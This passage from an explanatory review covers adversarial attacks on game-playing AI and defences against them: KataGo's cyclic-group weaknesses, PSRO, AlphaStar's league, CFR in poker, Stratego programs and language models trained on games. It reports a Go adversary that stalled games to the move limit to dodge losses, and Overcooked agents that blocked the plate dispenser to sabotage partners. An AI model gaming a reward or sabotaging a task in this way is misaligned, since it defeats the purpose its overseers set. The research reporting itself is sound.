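| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits faced by the adversary in training |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
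| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| **Total** | **282** | **5,114** | |

Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. This is partly because a defender faces one fixed plan and only has to learn the reply, while an attacker must discover one that works over a hundred moves or more. Attacks also require more computing as the victim searches more.

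These figures are encouraging for a developer who waits for others to report attacks, because each repair takes few resources. They are much less encouraging for a developer who wants to remove the weaknesses before anyone exploits them, because that developer must also produce new attacks in every round, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage.

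The ninth adversary beats the networks from all nine rounds, even at 4,096 visits, although the middle rounds had seemed to show that the defence was working. The round 1 adversary reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, but the round 5 adversary reached only 32 in 862 GPU-days. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their opponents at as few as 16 visits. These earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first partly successful strategy they found, in which case their poor results are weak evidence that the networks had become harder to beat.

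The amount of compute needed for a successful attack is very hard to predict. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even against deep search. The atari adversary's progress had levelled off when the researchers stopped training it, and they say they can't tell whether it would have stayed level or jumped in the same way.

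The shares of computing that the researchers report also depend on what one counts. They put the ninth adversary's training at 26 per cent of the final network's. Both totals include the computing used for the original adversary and the first eight attacks, since the adversary developed through them and the network trained against them. The ninth attack itself added 1,005 GPU-days, about 4 per cent of the network's total. Similarly, the large-ring adversary used 9 per cent as much computing as the May 2024 network, counting everything it was built on, but its final stage took 293 GPU-days, less than 1 per cent. The smaller figures apply to an attacker who can start from an existing adversary.

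Developing an attack can take a good deal of supervision as well as computing power. While training the gift adversary, the researchers noticed that it was dragging out games with repeated captures until they reached a limit of 900 moves, when the program scored them as they stood. At one stage 59 per cent of its games ended this way. The researchers cut the share to 22 per cent by counting such games as losses, but eliminated them only by imposing a penalty worse than the heaviest possible defeat.

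### How far a defence carries over

Judged by how much computing it takes to train an attacker, these defences look strongest when the program searches deeply. At 4,096 visits, neither of the new adversaries from outside the series won more than 5 per cent of games against the final network, though one of them had used slightly more computing in total than the original adversary, which won 97 per cent against the undefended network. Wang and colleagues likewise found that retraining their adversary against the May 2023 network took more computing for each percentage point gained than attacking an undefended one. They thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, KataGo would eventually take too much computing to exploit.

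With less search, the defence seems to have added very little to the compute needed for a successful attack. The atari adversary was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, after about 500 GPU-days. That is less than the original adversary needed to learn to beat the undefended network.

With more search, the defended programs quickly overcome the gift and atari attacks. But they need more extra search to overcome the strongest cyclic adversaries than to overcome copies of themselves, so Tseng and colleagues judge that none of the programs meets this standard.

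Programs trained to resist these attacks clearly fail the human standard. Tseng and colleagues argue that an amateur would find the right move against the attacks almost every time. Against the ring attacks in their main examples, a player only needs to capture the adversary's small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Against the gift attack, the player only needs to avoid offering the gift, and against the atari attack, to avoid filling their own last liberty. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries varied the size of the inner group, the ring's location and whether the inner group contained repeated captures, but a person who could beat one version could almost certainly beat them all.

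The networks learned to resist some attacks they had not trained against. Tseng and colleagues tested them against an unfamiliar opponent, the cyclic adversary that had trained on KataGo's December 2023 network. The networks' resistance improved steadily over the first four rounds but little over the next five, and the adversary won 5 per cent of its games against the final network. The ninth adversary won 36 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, without having trained on it.

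KataGo's developer thinks there are too many kinds of ring for training to cover. In his comment on *Beyond the Board*, he lists about ten things that can vary, including the size of the ring, the size of its eye, whether its stones are solidly connected, whether the inner group is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Ten features with only three possibilities each would give 59,049 combinations. In his view, an adversary finds one or two that work, more or less by chance, and is not rewarded for finding the rest. If he is right, each round of training removes only a few of a very large number of weaknesses. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn what they have in common.

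His account also suggests that a successful defence would need either training that covers far more rings or a network that learns the general rule from a limited number of examples, as people do. Training could cover far more rings if attacks took much less computation to find, which is the first remedy that Tseng and colleagues propose. They also suggest a program that keeps learning while the attacker trains against it, and methods that train against a population of opponents or aim directly at an equilibrium. Those methods might discover rings without anyone having to supply them. In Go Magic's podcast interview, Wu said that nobody really knows how to make neural networks reliably robust to positions with circular groups.

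### Networks released since 2024

The May 2024 network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo had already begun releasing a larger, stronger series that month. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger networks because their modified version of the program would have needed more work to run them. KataGo's training site records a still larger network in April 2026 and the switch to transformer networks for self-play in late August.

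Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these networks against a newly trained adversary, so the large-ring attack on the May 2024 network remains the latest evidence of how well KataGo resists one. The newer networks may well be harder to beat, since they are stronger and the work on known weaknesses has continued. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, which lists specially trained versions, says that training to fix blind spots and misjudged positions was still under way in 2025. It warns that a popular version that some users trained privately for competitions might lack these fixes. It also cautions that a small network, apparently optimised for matches against superhuman opponents, might be fragile when behind or in unfamiliar situations.

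The strength ratings on KataGo's site can't show whether its networks resist adversarial attacks, because the ratings come from more than two million games in which those networks play each other. The site uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but all of them come from KataGo, and none was trained to find another's weaknesses.

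## Training against many opponents or towards an equilibrium

The remedies that Tseng and colleagues suggest for Go include training against a population of opponents and aiming directly at an equilibrium. Both ideas predate the attacks on KataGo, and researchers have tried them in other games.

### Building up a set of policies

Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a general way to choose training opponents, in the same paper where they introduced the joint-policy correlation test. PSRO treats each whole policy as a single move in a much smaller game.

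1. Give each player a set containing one policy, which moves at random.
2. Play the policies against each other many times and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. From the table, compute a mixture for each player, meaning a probability for each policy in the set.
4. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each player against opponents who draw a policy from their mixtures before each game.
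5. Add the new policies to the sets and return to step 2.

The procedure outputs the final mixture, and a player uses it by drawing one policy from it at random before each game. Several familiar training methods differ only in how they set the mixture in step 3.

| Opponent policies that get the weight | Method |
|---|---|
| Only the one still in training | Independent reinforcement learning, or self-play if both players share a policy |
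| Only the newest finished one | Iterated best response |
| All finished ones equally | Fictitious play |
| Whichever the equilibrium of the table uses | Double oracle |

If the double oracle version starts rock-paper-scissors with only rock, the best response is paper. With both in the table, the equilibrium is always to play paper, so the next response is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no response can beat it. Exploitability falls to zero after two rounds of training, whereas with fictitious play it was still 1/6 after six. But the method had to find every move in the game first. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen in the worst case, though equilibria in many larger games seem to need only a small share of the possible strategies.

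Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* that PSRO's mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. As with fictitious play, this assumes that step 4 finds best responses. They extend the method to other games by aiming for a correlated equilibrium, in which a trusted device recommends a move to each player, as a traffic light does for drivers. This version also provably converges, but agents from separate training runs would still need to follow the same device.

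Even in zero-sum games, new policies trained only against equilibrium mixtures never encounter positions that the equilibrium policies avoid, which is how the neglected reply survived in the two-decision game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the set a minimum probability. In a set of ten policies, the setting that worked best in their poker experiments would give each one at least 4 per cent.

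Training the policies one after another is slow, so for large games they used a parallel approximation called deep cognitive hierarchies. The researcher fixes the number of levels in advance. Level 0 moves at random, and all higher levels train at the same time, each against a mixture of policies from its own level and those below, using periodically updated copies of those policies. They tested ten levels in laser tag.

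| Map | Loss, independent learners | Training partners, hierarchy | Strangers, hierarchy | Loss, hierarchy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| small2 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| small3 | 60.7% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 13.1% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |

(For small3, the published loss is 8.2 per cent, but calculating it from the two means gives 13.1 per cent.) On small4, the score with strangers nearly tripled, from 5.71 to 15.90, while the score with training partners fell only from 20.15 to 18.72. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, since the loss on small4 was 24.6 per cent with three levels and 15.6 per cent with five. In pathfind, where independent learners already had no trouble with strangers, the method lowered average reward from about 109 to 90.

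The laser tag experiments showed that varied opponents make agents less dependent on a familiar partner, but they did not measure how the agents would do against an opponent trained to beat them. Leduc poker is small enough to compute that exactly. Lanctot and colleagues used it to compare PSRO and its parallel version with neural fictitious self-play. PSRO's NashConv, a measure of exploitability, fell faster at first, but neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. PSRO won more than neural fictitious self-play against fixed opponents, including one that played at random.

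The researchers suggest that PSRO's policies learned to recognise and exploit an opponent's flaws during a hand, because each response is trained to do so. They also think fictitious self-play learned more accurate probabilities for decisions late in a hand. PSRO randomises only when it draws a policy for the whole hand, whereas fictitious self-play trains one network to reproduce the average behaviour at every decision. A developer who compared their winnings against weak players would have chosen PSRO, even though it was more exploitable.

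### A cheaper version from 2026

PSRO needs many games mainly because it trains a separate response for every player in every round, and the games used to train one player's response are not reused for the others. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) have all players follow their current mixtures in one batch of games, then train every player's response on that shared record. In their Leduc poker experiments, 100 rounds with 10,000 hands per response take two million hands under ordinary PSRO and one million with the shared record. The reduction grows with the number of players.

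The simplest form of this stopped improving at a higher NashConv than PSRO reached. A record of games between the current policies contains little about moves those policies rarely make, and a best response may need those moves. The most successful fix was to have players follow the response still in training half of the time while they generate the record. This came close to PSRO's NashConv with half as many hands, and switching to ordinary PSRO in every tenth round closed the remaining gap using about 100,000 more hands.

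Bighashdel and colleagues also prove a bound for two-player zero-sum games. If each response falls short of the best one by at most $\epsilon$, and players explore with probability $\delta$, then no player can gain more than

$$\epsilon + 2R\delta$$

by abandoning the final mixture, where $R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. At $\delta=0.5$, the setting that worked best, the second term is equal to $R$. No player in any game can gain more than $R$ by switching, so the theorem guarantees nothing at that setting. The better evidence is the exact NashConv in Leduc poker. The largest other tests were simple chasing and pushing games, where the researchers could only estimate NashConv by training three attackers per player and keeping the best.

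### AlphaStar's league

In StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, many strategies beat one another in cycles. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play it in a league that resembles PSRO, except that some agents are trained to find weaknesses in other agents. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

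The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races. Three main exploiters trained against the current main agents to find their weaknesses. Six league exploiters trained against all past players in the league to find strategies that none of them could handle. All the agents started from networks that imitated human games. Whenever a main exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy of it as a permanent opponent and reset it to its starting network. It then searched again for a weakness, perhaps a different one.

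The main agents played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players. They used the rest for exploiters and for old opponents they had forgotten how to beat. They met a past player more often if it was hard for them. If an agent beats opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, then $B$'s share of those games is proportional to

$$(1-x_B)^p$$

where a larger $p$ concentrates training more on the hardest opponents. Suppose $p$ is 1 and an agent beats three opponents in 99, 90 and 40 per cent of games. They receive about 1, 14 and 85 per cent of its training games, whereas fictitious play would give them a third each. This directly addresses the problem with average reward, because a rare opponent that wins most of its games no longer has a negligible effect on training.

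Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the design in a simplified setup with one map and one race. Plain self-play produced a strong agent, with an Elo rating of 1,519, but its win rate against the past opponent it did worst against averaged only 46 per cent. Fictitious self-play raised that to about 70 per cent, but the agent's rating was only 1,143. A mixture of self-play and the weighted scheme did well on both measures. Adding the exploiters then raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The whole league's performance against other leagues, which the researchers use to measure exploitability, rose from 6 to 62 per cent.

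These are worst cases among opponents that the training runs had already produced. The tests did not include a new agent trained to beat a frozen copy of the finished AlphaStar. The main exploiters did worse as training went on, and the main agents improved against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. Both results suggest greater robustness, but the exploiters could also have declined because they were getting stuck in training, as several of the adversaries in Go seem to have done.

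AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of active human players on the official European server. It played under anonymous accounts, and the final version played only 30 games with each race. Vinyals and colleagues state that these conditions do not directly measure how well people could exploit it by playing it repeatedly. The AI researcher Dave Churchill said he thought AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen (Garisto, 2019).

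### How much a population helps against a new attacker

Gleave's humanoid runner learned to resist one adversary and then lost to the next. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) guessed that the runner had met too few different adversaries. They tested this idea in two much simpler games, so it remains open whether training against a population of adversaries would have protected the humanoids. Unlike AlphaStar's test, theirs included an attacker trained from scratch against the frozen agent.

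In "Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training", Czempin and Gleave trained one agent, the protagonist, against a population of opponents that differed only in their random seeds. One of the games was laser tag, changed so that a player who is hit loses a point, which makes it zero-sum. Each protagonist trained for 25 million time steps. An attacker needed fewer than 15 million time steps on average to start beating an agent trained by ordinary self-play, and almost twice as many to start beating a protagonist trained with 80 opponents.

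Every opponent also trained for 25 million steps, so this defence took 81 times as much training as self-play to roughly double the training an attacker needed. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained agents on average. Against self-play agents, the attackers' results got worse after about 20 million steps, so by the end self-play looked like the better defence. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play agents is less stable. Self-play agents ranged from easy to hard to beat, while population-trained agents varied less.

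The other game, Simple Push, has two landmarks. One player knows which is the target, and the other has to work it out from how its opponent moves. The standard attack failed in this game until the researchers let the players send each other messages from a list of 50 symbols. The messages have no effect on movement or scoring, and an ideal player would ignore those from its opponent. Agents trained by self-play did not reliably do so, which is a failure of context invariance. Training with two opponents removed most of the weakness, and larger populations did not help further.

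Czempin and Gleave think that the number of opponents needed in training depends on how many broad strategies a game has, not on how many positions. A large game with few broad strategies would then need few opponents, but Go could need many if, as KataGo's developer believes, there are very many kinds of vulnerable ring. Opponents that differ only in their random seeds may also play alike, and Czempin and Gleave suggest that fewer might be enough if training pushed them to play differently.

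### Finding faults in a partner without sabotage

In cooperative games, agents rewarded for a partner's failure may sabotage the task, as Lauffer and colleagues found in a small Overcooked kitchen. Earlier methods for training diverse partners produced agents that scored 220 or 240 with their usual partners and about 2 with others. These agents stood in front of the plate dispenser to stop anyone finishing a dish, although they looked like agents with incompatible conventions.

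To keep the adversary rational (a best response to some possible partner), Lauffer and colleagues' algorithm, rational policy gradient, gives it a separate training partner called a manipulator. The adversary only ever tries to earn a high score with its manipulator. The manipulator chooses how to play so that the habits the adversary picks up will work badly with the victim. With $\theta$ for the adversary's parameters, $\phi$ for the manipulator's and $O$ for the harm done to the victim, one round of updates is

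$$\theta' = \theta + \nabla_\theta\, U(\theta,\phi),\qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi + \nabla_\phi\, O(\theta')$$

The manipulator's update differentiates through the adversary's learning step, since $\theta'$ depends on $\phi$. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

In the same kitchen, a self-play agent that scored 240 with itself scored 4.6 with an adversary trained this way. The agent's strategy relied on the two cooks moving around each other clockwise, but the adversary went anticlockwise. This test is fair, unlike blocking the plates, because a partner could reasonably go anticlockwise. When the researchers used the algorithm to train a diverse pair of agents together, the agents scored 240 both with their usual partners and with each other.

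A harder comparison uses a game in which two players collect red or green coins without seeing each other and earn a reward for choosing the same colour. The researchers froze agents trained in various ways and attacked them with two rational adversaries. One minimised the victim's reward, and the other searched for partners with whom the victim did badly but another agent did well.

| Victim's training | Reward in training | Against the reward-minimising attack | Against the comparative attack |
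|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Rational policy gradient, for diversity | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Rational policy gradient, against a reward-minimiser | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Rational policy gradient, against a comparative adversary | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The reward-minimising attack missed a serious weakness in the self-play agent. The agent trained for diversity had the same weakness, although diversity training had produced the flexible cooks in Overcooked. Only the agents trained with adversaries stayed above 0.7 under both attacks. Lauffer and colleagues also tested versions of Hanabi with three or four colours, but not the full game. The method's adversaries are not proven to find the worst rational partner, so these scores are worst cases only among the attacks tried.

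### Minimising regret in poker

A population covers only the opponents that training produces, while counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) works through every decision in the game. This is why CFR has the best measured worst-case performance of any method in this section. Bowling, Burch and colleagues applied it to two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*.

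Regret is how much more a player would have earned by choosing a different action. CFR plays a strategy against itself and keeps a running total of regret for every action at every decision point. "Counterfactual" means that it works out this regret as if the player had deliberately tried to reach that point, so the player's own reluctance to go there doesn't reduce it. If $R(a)$ is the total for action $a$, the next round chooses $a$ with probability

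$$\sigma(a)=\frac{\max(R(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R(b),0)}$$

or chooses evenly if no total is positive. With totals of −2 for folding, 1 for calling and 3 for raising, a player would never fold, would call a quarter of the time and would raise otherwise. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

The researchers used a faster variant, CFR+, which resets negative totals to zero. If folding in the example then proves better by 1 chip, its total without the reset rises from −2 to −1, and the player still never folds. With CFR+, the total rises from 0 to 1, and the player immediately starts folding again. CFR+ also goes through the whole game in every round. In the two-decision game, it would calculate what the odd-looking move earns even if player 1 had stopped making it, which would reveal a bad reply to that move.

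Limit hold'em has about $3.19\times10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38\times10^{13}$ once equivalent hands are merged. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each, about 900 years of work for a single core. Storing the numbers uncompressed would have taken 262 terabytes, but compression reduced this to 10.9 terabytes.

Bowling and colleagues then computed the worst-case opponent exactly. It wins an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand against the strategy. This is the strategy's actual exploitability, whereas a trained attack would give only a lower bound. To show how small it is, they imagine a perfect opponent playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those roughly 61 million hands, the opponent would still have at least a one-in-twenty chance of being behind through bad luck.

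No match against people could have established this. An earlier program, Polaris, had won the first meaningful match against professional players of the same game. Researchers later found it was exploitable, according to course slides from Swarthmore College. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish beating the best people from solving a game.

The same thoroughness limits where CFR works, because its memory use grows with the number of decision points, and Go has far too many to store. Programs for larger poker games have used simplified versions of the game or neural networks that generalise between situations, but the worst case is then much harder to measure exactly. Karthikeyan and Pant note that nobody has yet extended CFR satisfactorily to games with continuous actions and many-dimensional states, such as racing.

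### Regularised learning in Stratego

Stratego is far too large for CFR in this form. Each player arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, whose identities stay hidden until they fight, and tries to capture the other's flag. Zhang and colleagues give an estimate of $10^{535}$ possible states. DeepMind's program DeepNash, described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), learned the game through self-play, with the reward changed to discourage cycling.

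The change penalises a player for departing from a reference policy, which comes from an earlier stage of the agent's own training. Diplodocus had a similar penalty in Diplomacy, but its reference policy imitated people. The penalty makes learning settle at a fixed point instead of circling. The policy at that point then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

The lopsided rock-paper-scissors policy from the first section, with rock at 0.5, paper at 0.3 and scissors at 0.2, can illustrate this. If that policy is the reference and the penalty has a weight of 1, two learning players settle at about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20, and exploitability falls from 0.30 to 0.23. With the resulting policy as the new reference, exploitability falls to 0.12. The next step raises it to 0.17, because the policy spirals towards equal thirds and exploitability can rise along the way. If every step is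 solved exactly, the policy does converge to equal thirds. DeepNash approximates each step with a neural network trained on sampled games, so the proof doesn't establish how close it came to equilibrium.

DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games against people on the Stratego site Gravon, as ForkLog reports, and ranked in the top three. DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium and is therefore very hard to exploit, and presented the ranking as a result of this. The ranking is good evidence of skill, but it can't show that DeepNash is hard to exploit, because KataGo would have topped any such ranking in Go even though a novice-level player could beat it.

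Three years later, a program called Ataraxos became the first to surpass the best human players at Stratego. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) estimate that training it cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for earlier efforts. Ataraxos also learns through regularised self-play. It starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both together as training proceeds. The strong penalty stops learning from cycling or diverging while updates are large, but it would prevent the policy from playing well if it stayed strong to the end.

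Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network predicts what the opponent's hidden pieces might be, and the program plays out its candidate moves for several of these predictions. It then adjusts its policy for that one decision, using the same method as in training.

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in Stratego history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. The match was a somewhat better test of robustness than an ordinary ranking because Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, visitors with a range of styles won 2 of 40 games against it.

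Twenty games are still very few for finding an exploit. KataGo's adversary needed about a million, and people had used KataGo for years without noticing its trouble with rings. Niemeijer's result makes it unlikely that Ataraxos has a weakness an expert could find in a few weeks of play, but it can't rule out one that only a trained adversary would find.

Plain self-play can also produce wins over people, so such wins don't show that a program's robustness comes from regularisation. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for Generals.io, a strategy game with hidden information, for seven days on four graphics processors, without using a population or a method designed to reach an equilibrium. The program beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

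### Whether the methods have been tested at the scale of Go

In two-player zero-sum games, PSRO, CFR and the exact form of DeepNash's method are all proven to approach an equilibrium. AlphaStar's league has no comparable proof. Only CFR has produced a strategy with an exactly measured worst case for a game that people play competitively. Outside two-player zero-sum games, even a proven equilibrium doesn't protect an agent from partners or rivals who follow a different equilibrium.

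Go's size alone doesn't rule out training against many opponents or towards an equilibrium. Stratego has far more possible states than Go, and AlphaStar's league trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 specialised processors. Researchers exposed KataGo's weaknesses by freezing the finished program and using a lot of computing power to train an opponent to beat it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of AlphaStar, DeepNash or Ataraxos, or to have trained a superhuman Go program with PSRO or regularised learning and then attacked it.

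The closest example in Go is the nine-round adversarial training, which, like PSRO, added a new attacker each round. However, it drew mostly on self-play and the latest attacker, and never computed an equilibrium mixture. Its nine attacks took an average of 568 GPU-days each. If Go needed 80 opponents, as many as Czempin and Gleave used in laser tag, training them at that rate would take about 45,000 GPU-days, or roughly 125 years on one GPU. A large laboratory could supply that much computation, but it might not be enough to secure the agent. The 80 opponents in laser tag only delayed the attacker, and several of the Go attackers kept using one kind of ring, so a larger population might still contain many versions of the same few attacks.

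## Language models rewarded for winning games

The agents in the earlier sections learned only from games, either their own or ones that people had played. Before a language model is trained on games, it learns to predict text, including text about rules, strategy, probability and bluffing. It might cope better with an unfamiliar opponent because it could reason about what the opponent is doing. Researchers have begun to train language models on games, though often in the hope that the skills will carry over to mathematics and other reasoning.

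Success at that would not show that the models play robustly, because reasoning better in general, playing the same game better against new opponents and being hard to exploit are separate achievements. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random with equal probability cannot be exploited, even though this takes no reasoning, while someone who reasons well but always opens with rock is easy to beat.

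### How a game's outcome trains a language model

On each turn, the model reads a description of the game so far and writes a reply, usually some reasoning followed by a move. A program extracts the move from the reply and updates the game. The model's policy is the probability it gives to each possible reply.

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, and the prompt told it which side it was on. It received a reward $R$ of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end. For each role in each game, the researchers kept a running average $b$ of past rewards and subtracted it from the new one:

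$$A = R - b$$

Training makes everything the model wrote in that game more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model averages 0.4 when it moves first at tic-tac-toe and −0.4 when it moves second. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so the model gets less credit for a win helped by the advantage of moving first. When the researchers left out the separate averages, the models' reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on reasoning tests fell.

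Several other teams use a related method, group relative policy optimisation. The model replies several times from the same starting point, and the average reward of those replies replaces $b$.

Both methods raise the average reward over the opponents and situations in training, as training does for other game-playing agents. They also give the same credit to every sentence in a won game, whether it was sound analysis or a lucky guess.

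### Habits that suit the training opponents

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, on recorded matches against six programs in a version of hide-and-seek. In this version, two players each choose one of two actions, 50 times in a row. The seeker gains a point when the choices are the same and loses one when they differ, and the hider's score is the opposite.

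One of those programs repeats its last action after a win and switches after a loss. Another models how its opponent learns. The scores below are averages over 20 matches.

| Opponent | Met in training | Score as seeker | Score as hider |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Simple rule-follower | Yes | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| Program that models its opponent's learning | Yes | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| The same kind of program, one level deeper | No | −1.2 | +0.5 |
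| GPT-5.4 | No | −8.6 | −17.5 |

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these results, because the model did about as well against the deeper program as against the version it had trained with. It earned its large scores only against a predictable opponent, and it lost heavily to a capable one that could adapt to it.

The effect of reinforcement learning is also unclear, because there are no matched scores from before it. The model had already learned from examples of correct choices in the same game. In a separate test against GPT-5.4, another version that had learned only from such examples scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider, so a model can play poorly as hider without reinforcement learning.

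A much larger model from the same family, with 72 billion parameters and no training on the game, showed the same pattern despite its general knowledge. In one test, it scored 48 against the rule-follower, where the maximum was 50. Against the program that models its opponent's learning, it scored −13.0 as seeker and −16.1 as hider.

Hide-and-seek is a two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium strategy is to choose each action at random half the time, which averages zero against any opponent. The trained model lost 17.5 points as hider, or 0.35 a round, so its exploitability in that role is at least about 0.35 out of a maximum of 1.

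The reward helps explain this weakness. Xie and colleagues rewarded the model mainly for predicting the opponent's next action in a recorded match, and then for choosing the action that would beat the predicted one. They did not reward it for its score in a match. The model therefore gained nothing by being unpredictable, and a recorded opponent could not exploit it for being predictable.

In *TEXTCRAFT*, Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced the effect of individual training opponents more directly, using a different kind of learning that left the models' weights unchanged. A student model played a text-based war game against scripted bots. A stronger model read records of these games and wrote a handbook of up to eight pieces of advice, which the student received with the rules in later games.

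The game's three basic units work like rock-paper-scissors, with marauders beating soldiers, soldiers beating strikers, and strikers beating marauders. The student GPT-5.6 Luna trained against different bots and then played 80 games against eight language models that had no handbooks.

| Training opponent | Main advice in the later handbook | Wins after 3 rounds of training | Wins after 6 rounds |
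|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bot that builds only soldiers | Build marauders | 58 | 63 |
| Bot that attacks early | Build many more workers | 63 | 44 |
| Four different bots | Scout, then choose units | 50 | 50 |
| Bot that builds only marauders | Build strikers | 32 | 23 |

Luna lost its first four training games against the marauder bot and won the next twenty. Nothing in its training results indicated that the strikers would fail against other opponents. Against those opponents, 83 per cent of its basic units' hits landed in matchups that the rules make unfavourable.

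The marauder advice carried over well because many language models, like the soldier bot, favour soldiers. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, opens with them in almost every game. If the eight opponents had mostly built marauders, advice to build strikers would probably have seemed to generalise instead. Training against four bots gave Luna more flexible advice but fewer wins than training against the soldier bot alone, which makes sense if the test opponents mostly shared one weakness. Artiles and colleagues ran each student's training only once per condition, so smaller differences between the rows may be due to chance.

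The decline after training against the early attacker resembles the neglected reply in the two-decision game. Luna won every training game from the second round onwards, so the stronger model saw only wins when it wrote the handbooks. With no defeats to prompt a correction, the recommended limit on workers rose from 8 or 9 to between 20 and 24. Luna's wins against other language models fell from 63 to 44.

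A further test separated the effect of general knowledge from that of experience. The model that wrote the handbooks wrote another from the rules alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 won none of its ten games against Sonnet with this handbook, compared with 35 of 70 with seven handbooks based on game records. The rules-based handbook covered every part of the game but didn't specify which choices Haiku should make, whereas the others all prescribed the same definite plan.

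Even with that plan, Haiku never beat Claude Opus 5, which countered the marauder opening and adapted as the game went on. Luna's handbook included instructions to choose units based on what the enemy had built, but Luna won only two games against Opus. Artiles and colleagues conclude that one model can give another a written strategy, but not the ability to change that strategy when it stops working.

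An agent sometimes performs better against an opponent after training against a different one. In *GIFT* (2026), Lyu, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play tic-tac-toe against one of two fixed language models, then tested it in 100 games against Gemini 2.5 Flash. It won 75 games after training against Qwen3-14B, compared with 46 after training against Gemini itself. The training against Gemini must therefore have stopped well short of a best response.

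Lyu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-14B, the stronger player, pushed the model to learn more robust strategies. But the win rate is a poor measure of robustness in tic-tac-toe. Two perfect players always draw, so a player can win only if the opponent makes a mistake, and the test counted both draws and losses as failures. The figure of 75 therefore shows that the model learned to exploit Gemini's mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model stopped making its own. In a word game where players try to identify a spy, the training opponent made little difference, with 38 successes after training against Gemini and 33 after training against Qwen.

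### Gains outside the training games

Liu and colleagues found that self-play improved reasoning well beyond the games. They tested five models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, before and after training. The training included no such questions.

| Model | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 44.5% | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 49.6% | 10.1 |
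| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 33.8% | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.9% | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 61.8% | 1.4 |

The first three are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The other two had already learned to follow instructions or to reason step by step, and they gained much less. The base models' large gains may therefore come partly from learning to give a complete answer in the required form, which many kinds of training would teach. Training on Kuhn poker alone, a tiny game, raised the first model to 43.4 per cent, nearly as high as training on all three games did.

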